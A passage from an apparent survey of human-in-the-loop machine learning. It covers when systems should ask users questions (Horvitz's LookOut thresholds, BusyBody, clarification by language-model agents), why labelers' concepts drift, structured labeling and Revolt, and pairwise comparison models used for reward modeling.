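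This is especially important with uncertainty sampling, because the system then asks mainly about items on which its predictions are little better than guesses. For the email with a 0.51 probability of being junk, the user would see the prediction "junk" without any sign that it was almost a guess. The studies by Rosenthal and Dey don't contradict this worry, because they measured how accurate the labels were, and people who mostly agree with a system can still give it accurate labels.

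### Praise and advice

In many experiments, people train a program by watching it act and rewarding or punishing what it does, without answering any questions. In her doctoral thesis, Thomaz (2006) argued that earlier work had not done enough to understand what people try to communicate when they teach a machine. She and Cynthia Breazeal studied this with a simulated kitchen in which a character learns to bake a cake. People dragged the mouse one way to reward the character and the other way to punish it, with longer drags giving a stronger signal.

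Amershi and colleagues report that Thomaz and Breazeal found people gave much more praise than blame. Knox and Stone later found the same tendency in experiments that included teaching a simulated robot frog to reach water. If a person praises most of what she sees, her silence may be mild criticism, so a system can't safely assume that an average reward of zero means neutral behavior.

People also used rewards to give advice. They could click on an object to give feedback about it, but Thomaz and Breazeal had told them that they couldn't tell the character what to do next. Many nevertheless rewarded objects that they wanted it to use, such as an empty bowl that it could pick up. If the character has just put down the flour when the person rewards the bowl, a program that treats every reward as feedback on past actions may wrongly attribute the reward to putting down the flour. When Thomaz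 and Breazeal changed the interface and the program to accept advice as well as feedback, the character learned significantly better.

Kaochar and colleagues (2011) gave people several ways to teach a simulated unmanned aircraft that a hidden person was operating. Participants could demonstrate a mission, give an example of a concept or give feedback, and they could test the aircraft at any time. None taught by feedback alone, and they generally gave feedback after teaching in some other way. People may thus see feedback as a way to correct something they have already explained, but a system that learns only from rewards gives them no chance to explain it first.

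### Would paid labelers put up with more?

The usual reply to findings like these is that paid labelers will tolerate questioning that volunteers won't. Simon's teachers were free to ignore its questions and had a concept of their own to teach, whereas a paid image labeler has agreed to answer every question and has no lesson plan to interrupt. Cakmak and colleagues make a similar distinction, contrasting their setting with work in which people only label queries. Many of active learning's successes came from paid work of that kind.

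Some evidence suggests that commitment matters. *Community-Guided Learning* (Peebles, Lu and colleagues, 2010), a paper on recognizing people's activities from their phones' sensors, reports that reliable labels from "low-commitment users are rare". Such users may use "dinner" for both a meal at home and a meal in a restaurant, although the sensor data differ greatly, or give the same situation different labels. The paper adds that even researchers make labeling mistakes. So greater commitment should get more questions answered, but it will not make borderline items clearer.

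People can also be motivated without payment. Rashid and colleagues (2006) told some visitors to the MovieLens website how valuable their film ratings would be to others. These visitors gave more ratings than those who saw no such message, and the effect was larger when the message was about people with similar tastes instead of the whole community. Simon's teachers likewise answered most of its informative questions, though they were not obliged to.

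None of these studies compared paid labelers with volunteers on the same questions, so they can't show how much payment changes. Payment probably reduces unanswered questions more than it reduces boredom, which could make the boredom harder to detect. When one of Simon's teachers thought a question was pointless, she skipped it, and the researchers could count the skips. A paid labeler who has "turned her brain off" still supplies a label, and nothing in the data distinguishes it from one she has thought about.

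## When should a system ask a person instead of acting or staying silent?

Simon asked its questions by fixed rules, such as one after every label, that did not account for how much an interruption would burden the teacher. About a decade earlier, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research had proposed a way to weigh that burden against the benefit of asking. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) is about office software, but its reasoning applies to any program that can act, ask or leave the user alone.

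### A calendar assistant that could ask

Horvitz wrote during a dispute about what interface researchers should work on. Some wanted to build agents, programs that observe what a user does and act for her. Others preferred to improve direct manipulation, in which she does the work herself by clicking and dragging things on the screen. Pattie Maes, who built agents, and Ben Shneiderman, a leading advocate of direct manipulation, had published a debate on the subject in 1997.

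Horvitz wanted to combine automation and direct manipulation in a mixed-initiative interface, where either the person or the system can take the next step. He accepted that designers shouldn't use complex reasoning to patch a bad interface. He also thought existing agents guessed badly at users' goals, acted at bad moments and gave people too few ways to correct them.

Eric Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that worked on top of Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely she was to want to use her calendar. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for her to edit. If it couldn't identify a day and time, it showed her the most relevant day, week or month instead of guessing.

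Four of Horvitz's twelve principles apply directly to this choice. A system should consider its uncertainty about the user's goals, weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting, and time its actions according to what the user is paying attention to. It should also ask the user about the most important uncertainties, while considering that needless questions would bother them. In one mode, LookOut asked its questions through an animated character, which made an apologetic gesture and disappeared if the user was too busy to reply.

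### Three options and two thresholds

Horvitz gives each possible outcome a value between 0 and 1, called its utility. The expected utility of an option is the average of its outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. Suppose the outcomes for an email have these values:

| | She wants the calendar | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |
| Ask her | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

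Asking is slightly worse than opening the calendar when the user wants it, because she has to answer first. It is much better when she doesn't want the calendar, because a question is easier to dismiss than an unwanted window. Doing nothing still has some value when she wants the calendar, since she can open it herself.

If p is the probability that she wants the calendar, the expected utilities are:

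- acting: 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p
- asking: 0.85p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.15p
- doing nothing: 0.4p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p

Doing nothing and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.6p = 0.7 + 0.15p, which gives p = 0.40. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.15p = p, which gives p ≈ 0.82. LookOut should therefore do nothing below 0.40, ask between 0.40 and 0.82, and open the calendar above that. If it could not ask, it should open the calendar only above 0.625.

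At that point, asking has its largest advantage over the other two options, about 0.17. If the user is absorbed in writing a report and a question is 0.2 worse for her than usual, LookOut should never ask and should go back to the single threshold, even though it is just as uncertain about her goal.

Horvitz points out that the thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is in a hurry, so that doing nothing when she wants the calendar is worth only 0.1, the lower threshold falls from 0.40 to about 0.29. If she can close an unwanted calendar with one click, so that the mistake is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the upper threshold falls from 0.82 to about 0.57. So a system should ask for confirmation less often when an action is easy to undo. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) extends the calculation to include what an assistant learns when the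 user corrects its action.

### Where the numbers come from

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the user wants the calendar for about 70 percent of the emails to which LookOut gives a probability of 0.7. If LookOut gives 0.9 to emails for which the true figure is 0.7, it will open the calendar without asking, for an expected utility of 0.7, when asking would have given 0.805.

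LookOut's training set could cause such errors. Horvitz's team first trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If only one in ten messages in a real inbox is relevant, a 0.6 probability of relevance estimated from the balanced set should be about 0.14. Unless LookOut corrected for this, it would ask about messages that it should ignore. It could also learn from the user's own mail, saving a message as relevant if she opened her calendar soon after reading it, which would bring the proportions closer to the real ones.

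The utilities are harder to obtain because they depend on how the user feels about being interrupted. LookOut came with default values, and users could enter their own or just set the two thresholds. To decide when LookOut should step in, Horvitz measured how long several people read a message before they opened the calendar by hand. They took longer with longer messages, up to a limit, and LookOut adjusted its wait to match. He reports no experiment on whether people were better off with LookOut than without it.

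### Paying for labels

An answer about one email can also improve a system's later decisions. *Selective Supervision* (Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu, 2007) applies this idea to active learning by defining the value of a label as the expected fall in the total cost of the classifier's errors, minus the cost of obtaining the label. The system requests the label with the highest value and stops when no label is worth its cost.

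Kapoor and colleagues tested their system on voicemail. Someone has to listen to a message to label it, which they priced at one cent per second, and they priced each classification error at $10. If the classifier gives a message a probability p of belonging to a class, its expected error cost is (10 + 10) × p(1 − p), or $5 at p = 0.5 and $1.80 at p = 0.9. The system adds up these costs over all the messages, then calculates what the total would be after retraining with each of the two possible labels for one message. It averages the two totals, weighted by how likely each label is. If the total would fall by 50 cents on average and the message lasts 30 seconds, the label is worth 20 cents more than it costs.

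Kapoor and colleagues used 207 messages that one person had received over eight months. The classifiers used properties such as pitch, pauses and the time of the call. Each started with one labeled message per class and received labels for 20 more messages, chosen either at random or by value. The table shows the combined cost of errors and labels, averaged over 20 runs.

| Task | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, by value | Cost, random | Cost, by value |
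|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the caller personally close? | 67.8% | 72.9% | $635 | $519 |
| Is it a mobile phone? | 63.0% | 66.9% | $728 | $632 |
| Is it urgent? | 53.2% | 53.2% | $913 | $900 |

Choosing labels by value cut the cost by 18 percent on the first task and 13 percent on the second. It made no significant difference on the urgency task, where both classifiers did little better than chance. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that the urgent messages were too hard to separate from the others. A better choice of labels can't help much if the features don't distinguish the two classes.

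The experiment is better evidence for how the system chooses labels than for how it decides whether to ask at all. Labeling twenty half-minute messages would cost only $6, so this cost hardly affected the totals. Every run also used the same number of labels, which left the stopping rule untested. Kapoor and colleagues note that the rule may stop too early, because it evaluates labels one at a time and may miss pairs that are worth obtaining together. All 207 messages already had labels, so the experiment didn't involve interrupting anyone to ask for them.

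### Interrupting people to ask if they are busy

Kapoor and Horvitz (2008), in *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, applied the method to people at work. Their program, BusyBody, learned to predict when its user would mind an interruption, so that other software could hold back its alerts. It learned from signals such as typing, calendar entries and nearby conversation, and from the user's answers to pop-ups, which interrupted her to ask whether she was busy.

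Kapoor and Horvitz recruited 44 people at their organization and analyzed data from 37 who ran BusyBody for two weeks. Each person had one of four versions. The first prompted users at random times, and the second prompted them when the estimated probability that they were busy was between 0.25 and 0.75. The third prompted them when the expected benefit to the predictions outweighed the disruption. The fourth used the same rule but could also set aside old answers and bring them back later, since a pattern learned at the office might not hold at home.

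| Version | Questions per day | Answered "busy" | Accuracy after two weeks | Annoyance (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4 | 73% | 66% | 7.4 |
| Uncertainty | 19.7 | 64% | 63% | 6.4 |
| Cost and benefit | 16.2 | 63% | 71% | 6.2 |
| Cost and benefit, with forgetting | 4.7 | 47% | 70% | 4.9 |

The last version asked far fewer questions than the others and almost stopped asking after the first week. Its users found BusyBody less annoying than did users of the other three versions taken together, though the difference was barely significant (p = .049). The cost-benefit rule alone did not significantly reduce the number of questions compared with random timing, so much of the improvement probably came from the ability to forget.

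The annoyance ratings probably understate the difference, because all four versions also asked two random questions an hour to measure accuracy, and users couldn't tell these from the rest. The accuracy figures are less impressive, since people in the random group said they were busy 73 percent of the time. A program that always predicted "busy" would probably have beaten their version's 66 percent accuracy.

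Kapoor and Horvitz made up the cost of a question, setting it for everyone at $2 if the user was busy and $1 if she wasn't. One participant found the pop-ups more annoying under stress, which fixed costs can't capture. Even so, 22 of the 36 people who answered a survey afterwards thought training such a system would be worth the effort, though 24 of the 36 wanted the questions limited to a training phase of a few days.

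### From a formula to a guideline

In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Saleema Amershi, who had worked on CueFlik, and colleagues including Weld and Horvitz condensed 168 recommendations from research and industry into 18 guidelines for products that use AI. They note that eight of these match Horvitz's principles. Guideline 3 is to time services according to the user's current task and environment. Guideline 10, "Scope services when in doubt", is to ask for clarification or offer a more limited service when the system is uncertain about the user's goals.

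The guidelines are easier to apply than an equation, but they don't specify how much doubt justifies a question. Horvitz's thresholds did, given the value of each outcome. Amershi, Weld and colleagues asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples of each guideline in 20 products, including email, voice assistants and autocomplete. One practitioner thought an autocomplete feature followed Guideline 10 because it offered three or four suggestions instead of completing the text itself. Some found this guideline hard to check in a single session because they couldn't see when a system was in doubt. Many thought Guideline 3 did not apply to their product because the product acted only when the user requested something.

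### Do language-model agents ask when they should?

A chat assistant also waits for requests, so it seldom has to choose when to interrupt. But it has to decide whether to answer an unclear request or ask what the person meant. A language-model agent, which carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, has to make that decision repeatedly. It may also have to interrupt someone who has turned to other work.

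Some papers on these agents cite Horvitz directly. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites his second and fifth principles, on uncertainty about goals and on asking, and *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats his analysis as one case of a more general decision about when an agent should step in. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same rule as Kapoor and colleagues but credit it to a 1961 book on decision theory by Raiffa and Schlaifer. Horvitz also drew on decision theory, so the similarity does not prove that ideas passed from interface research to language model research.

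Dong and colleagues have the language model estimate how likely each possible goal is and how the user would answer a question. The agent asks only if the answer should improve the outcome by more than the penalty for asking. They compared this with the common practice of asking whenever the model's confidence falls below a set level. Suppose an agent is 80 percent sure, and the penalty for asking a question that would settle the matter is 0.5. If it is guessing an animal and a correct answer is worth 1, the question can add only 0.2, so the agent should guess. If it is making a medical diagnosis and a correct answer is worth 10, the question can add 2, so the agent should ask. An agent that asks whenever its confidence is below 90 percent would ask both times.

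In tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers set the value of each outcome and the penalty for each question. The experiment shows that a model can use the rule when it has those numbers, but an assistant talking to a stranger doesn't have them.

Without such a rule, models tend to ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites two earlier tests that suggest this. In one, ten language models showed a consistent bias against asking, which grew as the conversation went on. In the other, agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. The way developers collect human judgments may contribute. A labeler who compares single replies sees that a question delays the answer, but not how much better the later answer would be. Zhang and colleagues,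 cited in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, addressed this by basing the preferences on simulated later turns of the conversation.

The newest models still ask about only a minority of incomplete requests. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0 percent of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent, and no other model in more than 5 percent. Of the 609 questions that all the models asked, only 24 percent were about something the user had left out, and 53 percent were about something the user had already stated.

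Making a model ask more often can waste the user's time. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models instructed to ask either did so for every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested agents that turn plain-language requests into database queries. When the agents chose how many questions to ask, they often stopped too early, and requiring a set number improved their results. But when they had to ask ten, an average of 4.8 concerned a real ambiguity, 2.9 were unimportant, and the user couldn't answer 1.8.

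Whether an agent asks also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions for operating software systems. One model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked the user in 31.8 percent of runs under one harness and 10.5 percent under another, possibly because the first gave it an explicit tool for asking. Agents did not ask more often when the instructions put more of the system at risk, although Horvitz's rule implies that they should ask in a wider range of cases when a mistake would do more harm.

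In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between models. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, under four harnesses on 48 tasks, removing or blurring the goal, the background information or the restrictions on what the agent could do. When the goal was unclear, agents completed far fewer tasks, and some stopped to ask. When the restrictions were unclear, the completion rate fell by only 2 percentage points, but the share of runs that kept to the intended restrictions fell by 73 points.

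That second figure includes violations of restrictions that Huang and colleagues had left out of the instructions, so it does not show that the agents were disobedient. They estimated that answering the agents' questions would rescue much of the unfinished work but prevent few of the violations. An agent that does not know about a restriction may have no doubt about its instructions, so it would have no reason to ask even if it weighed the benefits and drawbacks of asking perfectly.

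Most of these studies measure whether questions help the agent, but not how much they burden the person. *LHAW* (2026) reports the improvement in performance per question on long tasks, but not the burden on the user. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) does draw on interface research from the 2000s, which found that the harm an interruption does depends on its timing. Simulated users make large tests practical, but they don't lose track of their work when an agent interrupts them. BusyBody also used invented values for the burden of interruptions, but its researchers could ask 36 people how annoying it had been.

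## Why does one person label the same item differently over time?

Even a well-timed question can get a different answer from the same person a month later. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) describes a test in which nine machine-learning experts labeled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, an expert gave 81.7 percent of the pages the same label both times and changed the label on about 37 pages.

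One reason is that a person's idea of the category can change as they label. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) called this concept evolution. It can make labels inconsistent and so harm the classifier. Suppose a woman is sorting web pages into "travel" and "not travel". She marks the first page that sells suitcases as travel. After twenty more shop pages, she decides that a travel page should help someone plan a trip, and she marks the next suitcase page as not travel. Both answers are reasonable, but the classifier receives them as contradictory examples. *Machine Teaching* (2017), in which Simard's group argued for studying the teacher, lists concept evolution among the problems that traditional machine learning does not address.

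Kulesza uses "concept evolution" to mean that the person changes while the items stay the same. In research on data streams, where items arrive continuously, the term instead means that new classes appear. Only eight of the 52 studies in *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) considered it. Concept drift usually refers to a change in the world, as when advertisers invent a new kind of junk mail and last year's filter stops working.

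### Slips, differences and changes of mind

Two labels for an item can also differ because someone misread the page or clicked the wrong button, or because two people define the category differently. For example, one person might count a page about lions as a page about cats while another doesn't, and each would label it the same way again next year.

Two measures help to tell these causes apart. Agreement between labelers, which papers on RLHF tend to report, is the share of items to which two people give the same label. Self-agreement is the share to which one person gives the same label on two occasions. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) describes agreement between labelers as a frequent check on whether labels are reliable, and argues that researchers should also use self-agreement to check whether labels are stable over time. If two people disagree about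 lions but each gives the same answer a month later, they have different concepts. If each also changes her own answer, their disagreement may have little to do with their opinions.

Both measures depend on how common a category is. If two people each mark 20 percent of pages as travel at random, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the pages. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by its largest possible value. The experts' 81.7 percent agreement would give a kappa of (0.817 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.43 for a category that covers 20 percent of the pages, and 0.63 for one that covers half of them.

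### How much of the inconsistency was carelessness?

A labeler whose idea of the category never changes can still disagree with herself by making mistakes. If she mislabels 10 percent of yes-or-no items, independently each time, her two labels match when she is right both times (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or wrong both times (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which is 82 percent of the time. This is almost exactly the experts' average, so that average alone is consistent with all nine having stable concepts and mislabeling one page in ten.

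Two people with the same concept and the same rate of slips would also agree with each other 82 percent of the time. So if two labelers agree with each other about as often as each agrees with herself, their disagreements are no evidence that they have different concepts. This comparison requires measuring how often each labeler agrees with herself, as well as how often the labelers agree with each other.

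The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If a labeler only makes random slips, a page is as likely to go from yes to no as from no to yes. If she has narrowed her idea of travel, more pages will go from yes to no than the other way. The researchers checked for this imbalance with a chi-square test of symmetry. For yes-or-no labels, the test squares the difference between the two kinds of change and divides the result by their sum. If the labeler only slipped, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The table shows two imaginary labelers who each changed 37 of 200 labels.

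| | Yes, then no | No, then yes | Self-agreement | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only slips | 19 | 18 | 81.5% | 0.03 |
| Has narrowed her category | 31 | 6 | 81.5% | 16.9 |

Six of the nine experts changed significantly on this test. If all nine had only slipped, the test would probably have flagged one or none. Six may be an undercount, because the test can miss concept evolution when changes cancel out, as when someone drops suitcase shops and adds an equal number of airline pages.

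But a lopsided change could have other causes. A tired labeler might be quicker to say no in the second session even if her idea of the category hasn't changed. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) treat a person's knowledge and exhaustion as part of the state in which they give feedback, and criticize applications of human feedback for often disregarding such factors. The test also compares the two sessions only as wholes, so it can't show whether an expert's idea changed gradually during the first 200 pages or in the weeks afterwards.

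Some of the experts were also probably more consistent than others. The standard deviation of their self-agreement was 6.8 percentage points, whereas chance alone would typically produce about 2.7 points if all nine had a true rate of 82 percent on 200 pages. Nine people are too few to show why they differed.

### Why repeated labels don't fix a changed concept

The usual remedy for slips is to have the person label each item several times and keep the majority label. Slips fall on different items each time, so the other labels outvote them. With a slip rate of 10 percent, the majority of three independent labels is wrong on 2.8 percent of items, and the majority of five on 0.9 percent. However, a developer who can collect only 3,000 labels may get a better classifier from 3,000 items labeled once than from 1,000 labeled three times.

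Averaging repeated labels removes errors that vary independently from one label to the next, but a change of concept shifts all the labels from the same period together. Suppose a woman labels the same pages once a week for five weeks. She counts lions as cats for the first three weeks, then decides that she meant only house cats. The majority label for every lion page is "cat", by three to two, so averaging preserves the idea she has given up. If she had changed her mind after two weeks, the majority would have matched her new idea, but only because of when she changed it.

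The same problem arises when she labels every page only once. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pages are about lions and she changes her mind halfway through. About 50 lion pages will be labeled "cat" and 50 "not cat", so by her present standard 5 percent of the training set is mislabeled. The same number of random errors would affect only about five lion pages, and the other 95 would outnumber them. Amershi and colleagues note that most learning systems can cope with occasional human error of this kind. But here all 50 errors fall on lion pages, so neither label has a majority there. A test set from the same session would have the same split, so no classifier could score much above 50 percent on its lion pages.

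Combining several people's labels helps if their ideas change in different directions. That may not happen if they all see the same pages in the same order, since the twentieth suitcase shop could have the same effect on everyone. Metz and colleagues raise a more basic problem, that there may be no true standard for the average to approach when people can judge an output only by subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences.

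### Sorting first and deciding later

An ordinary labeling tool shows an item, offers two or three fixed categories and records which one the person chose, but not why. If she later changes her mind about how to label pages about lions, she has to find them among everything she has labeled, and she may not remember that there were any.

Kulesza and colleagues proposed structured labeling, which lets a person organize items into groups within the usual categories. Amershi illustrates it with the question of whether an item is a cat. The labeler sorts pages into "yes", "no" and a third category, "could be", for those she isn't ready to decide. She puts the obvious pages into groups for definite cats and definite non-cats. When she comes to a page with a poster of a cat, she starts a new group under "could be" and tags it "cat poster" as a reminder of what it contains. Lions and cat blogs get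 their own groups. When the next poster appears, she adds it to the existing group instead of judging it from scratch. She can move a group to another category at any time, merge it with another or split it.

Suppose that after 300 pages the labeler has 25 lion pages under "could be" and decides that only house cats count. She moves the group to "no", and all 25 labels change at once. She has seen 25 such pages instead of one, so she has a better idea of what her decision will include. If four of the pages compare lions with house cats, she can split them off and keep them under "yes". According to a slide on the method in the University of Washington course, grouping and tagging make the labeler's decisions explicit, and moving, merging and splitting the groups help her revise them.

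The researchers also built an assisted version, which recommends a group for each new page and shows similar items to help the labeler decide. In the basic version, a person with 30 groups may forget that she has one for posters and start another, which the recommendations help prevent. But if she put the first lion page under "yes" in a hurry, a recommendation to add the next one could make her labels more consistent while repeating the mistake. She can still correct all the lion pages together, because they are in one group.

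### Did the groups make people more consistent?

The 2014 paper reports five experiments, including a controlled lab study. According to Amershi, people revised their labels significantly more often with structured labeling than with traditional labeling, labeled more consistently and preferred the new method. Her statistical tests for consistency, number of groups and number of revisions all have p-values of .038 or less. These tests compare the traditional, structured and assisted versions all at once, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the groups and how much from the recommendations.

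The most useful of these findings is that people revised more, because it suggests how the method works. CueFlik's users had shown that people will correct their labels if a tool makes it easy, but undo reverses only the most recent actions. With groups, a person can reverse a decision she made 200 pages ago. More revisions could mean that people were only wavering between two answers, but the higher consistency makes that less likely.

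Consistency is still only a partial measure of success, because more consistent labels need not match what the labeler wants from the classifier. Someone who marks every page as a cat, for example, is perfectly consistent. Grouping also takes time. It should help most with categories such as "travel" or "junk", where labelers discover the difficult cases as they work. It should help little with labeling photographs by whether they contain a train, since people will rarely need to revise their idea of a train.

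*The Exploratory Labeling Assistant*, a 2018 paper on labeling large document collections, criticizes the method because users who label single items or groups can't always tell what the model has learned from their labels. For example, a labeler who has separated lions from house cats may not find out whether the classifier can make the same distinction. Amershi suggests that the groups could help, because a developer can calculate the classifier's accuracy for each one. Separate figures for lions, or for single gestures in Wekinator, could reveal failures that the overall accuracy hides.

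### Using a crowd's disagreements

Structured labeling suits someone labeling for her own purposes. Many datasets instead come from online workers who label items for a stranger, the requester, and have to guess what she means by "cat". Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) argue in *Revolt* that incomplete or ambiguous instructions lead workers to interpret a category in different ways, and that the usual quality controls do not solve this problem. Screening out workers who disagree with the majority makes sense if they were careless. But if they had a reasonable but different idea of the category, the requester rejects honest work and loses evidence that the category was ambiguous.

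Revolt uses disagreement among workers to find ambiguous items. Several workers label each item, and if they agree, the item keeps that label. If they disagree, they explain their choices, read one another's explanations and sort the disputed items into named categories. The requester then decides how to label each category. For example, three workers deciding whether web pages are about cats may disagree about a lion page, because two count all members of the cat family and one thinks the requester wants only pets. The lion pages then form one category, which the requester can label with a single decision.

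The requester can also change that decision later without paying for new labels. For example, she can count lions as "no" for a pet shop classifier and "yes" for a zoo classifier. Chang and colleagues found that Revolt produced high-quality labels without written guidelines, but cost more than ordinary crowd labeling. A version in which the workers did not see one another's explanations cost more and was less accurate.

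Revolt can find an ambiguity only if it makes workers disagree. Suppose 80 percent of workers count lions as cats, and three randomly chosen workers label each page. All three will agree on 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52 percent of the lion pages, almost always that the page is about a cat. About half of the lion pages will therefore never reach the disputed group, and they will stay mislabeled if the requester decides that lions are not cats. More workers per page would reduce this problem but raise the price further. If every worker counts lions as cats and only the requester does not, Revolt will not detect the ambiguity.

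Requesters can also use workers' reactions to revise the categories themselves. In Park et al. (2024), 16 people tried DynamicLabels, a tool for refining label sets with feedback from a crowd. The tool helped machine-learning practitioners notice conflicts and difficult cases that they might otherwise have overlooked.

### Would a fixed written definition be enough?

One could object that all of this is a poor substitute for a good definition. If the requester wrote "pages about lions are not cat pages" before anyone started, workers would not disagree about lions and she would not forget her own decision. The objection has some merit, because a rule that settles a case can prevent both differences between people and later changes of mind. Search companies have given the people who judge their results detailed written guidelines.

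But the requester can write a rule about lions only if she has thought of lions. Chang and colleagues write that comprehensive guidelines are often prohibitively difficult to create even for seemingly simple concepts, and the nine experts' experience suggests why. Most of them had a different idea of the category after working through 200 pages, so someone who writes guidelines before seeing the pages will probably write down an idea that she would later have changed. The same applies when people grade language-model outputs, where researchers later called the change criteria drift. People can also interpret the same wording differently. Two people can read "a travel page helps someone plan a trip" and still disagree about whether a weather forecast counts, and one person may change her mind about it by next month.

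Guidelines can still be useful despite the results for structured labeling and Revolt, because a requester can turn the finished groups into rules for the next set of workers. Written rules are probably most useful after a first round of labeling, when she has seen the difficult cases. But the earlier labels will then follow the old definition. She can relabel all of them, which may be too expensive, or leave them and train the classifier on labels that follow two definitions.

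*Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the developer first identifies the items that a new definition might affect. Where the definition is exact, a program relabels them, and people review only those that need judgment or missing information. Suppose a company with 100,000 labeled emails decides that mail from its own suppliers no longer counts as junk. If its records list the suppliers' addresses, a program can relabel that mail. If the company also decides that unwelcome invitations are now junk, the program can find the invitations, but a person has to judge which ones are unwelcome, and she may judge some of them differently next month.

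## Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

People who label web pages as "cat" or "not cat" only pick a category, but people who judge essays, films or chatbot replies often have to give a score, such as 1 to 10. A person's use of the scale can change even if her opinion of the items doesn't. A common remedy is pairwise comparison, in which she sees two items and picks the better one. This assumes that people can compare two things more reliably than they can rate each one.

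Suppose a teacher grades essays from 1 to 10 in half points. In the morning she gives Ann's essay a 6. She would have given Ben's slightly weaker essay a 5.5, but by the time she reads it in the afternoon, a run of poor essays has made her a full point more generous, so Ben gets a 6.5 and finishes ahead of Ann. If she had compared the two essays side by side, she would have preferred Ann's at either time, because the shift would have raised both scores equally. *Rating or comparing?* (Gaudreau, Persaud and Tanrikulu, 2026) lists this kind of rescaling among the limitations of rating scales. People may also repeat earlier answers to stay consistent, or use only a few of the numbers.

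The shift cancels only because it is the same for both essays. If the teacher decides at noon that spelling matters more than argument, she may reverse her choice between Ann's and Ben's essays even when she sees them together. Comparisons therefore protect against a change in how she uses the scale, but not against concept evolution.

### Thurstone's law

The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the theory behind such comparisons in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He assumed that an observer's impression of a specimen varies from one occasion to the next. When she compares two specimens, she picks the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment. If A is usually only slightly more impressive than B, she will sometimes pick B. The share of times she picks A therefore indicates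 how far apart the two are.

In the simplest version of the law, the impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread for every specimen. If the gap between A and B equals the standard deviation of the difference between their impressions, she picks A 84 percent of the time, and if the gap is half as large, 69 percent. Thurstone later wrote in *The Measurement of Value* that the unit of measurement was "frankly subjective" but that the method provided checks of internal consistency. For example, a researcher can use the gaps between A and B and between B and C to predict how often people will prefer A to C, then test the prediction.

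An analysis of comparisons can misjudge the gaps between specimens if it assumes that people's impressions of each one vary equally. In one example from *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, people's impressions of specimen B vary 1.5 times as much as their impressions of A, and their impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as those of B. The gap between B and C is also 1.5 times the gap between A and B. People would still pick the better specimen 71 percent of the time in both pairs, so an analysis that assumed equal spread would conclude that the gaps were the same size.

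One possible reason comparing is easier is that people may have no absolute representation of subjective experiences. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) suggest this in *Preference Change Through Choice*, where they describe someone who would pay 20 pence to avoid a pain and, a few minutes later, 40 pence to avoid the same pain. If they are right, a person who rates an item is probably comparing it with whatever other items she happens to remember.

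### Turning choices into scores

Most later work uses Thurstone's model or a close relative that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a score, and the probability that A beats B is

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)),

where a and b are the two scores. If a is 3 and b is 2, this is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or 73 percent. A gap of 2 gives 88 percent, and equal scores give 50 percent.

Nobody observes the scores directly, so a program has to find the ones that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose people preferred essay A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons, B to C in 73 of 100, and A to C in 80 of 100. The first two results suggest gaps of 1 each, but then A should have beaten C 88 times. No set of scores fits all three results exactly. The program can start with every score at zero, which predicts 100 wins for each essay in its 200 comparisons. A won 153 and C won 47, so the program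 raises A's score and lowers C's. It keeps adjusting the scores until every essay's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. The final gaps are about 0.82 each, and the model predicts that A beats B 69 percent of the time and C 84 percent of the time.

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities the same, so researchers usually fix the average at zero. Three excellent essays compared only with one another could therefore receive the same scores as three dreadful ones compared the same way. The comparisons also have to link all the items. If people compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the pairs, researchers can't tell from the data which pair is better. And if A wins every comparison, its best-fitting score is infinite unless the researcher sets a limit.

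Reward models for language models commonly use the same formula. A neural network calculates each reply's score from its text instead of storing it, so it can score replies that nobody has compared.

### Search results on a five-point scale and side by side
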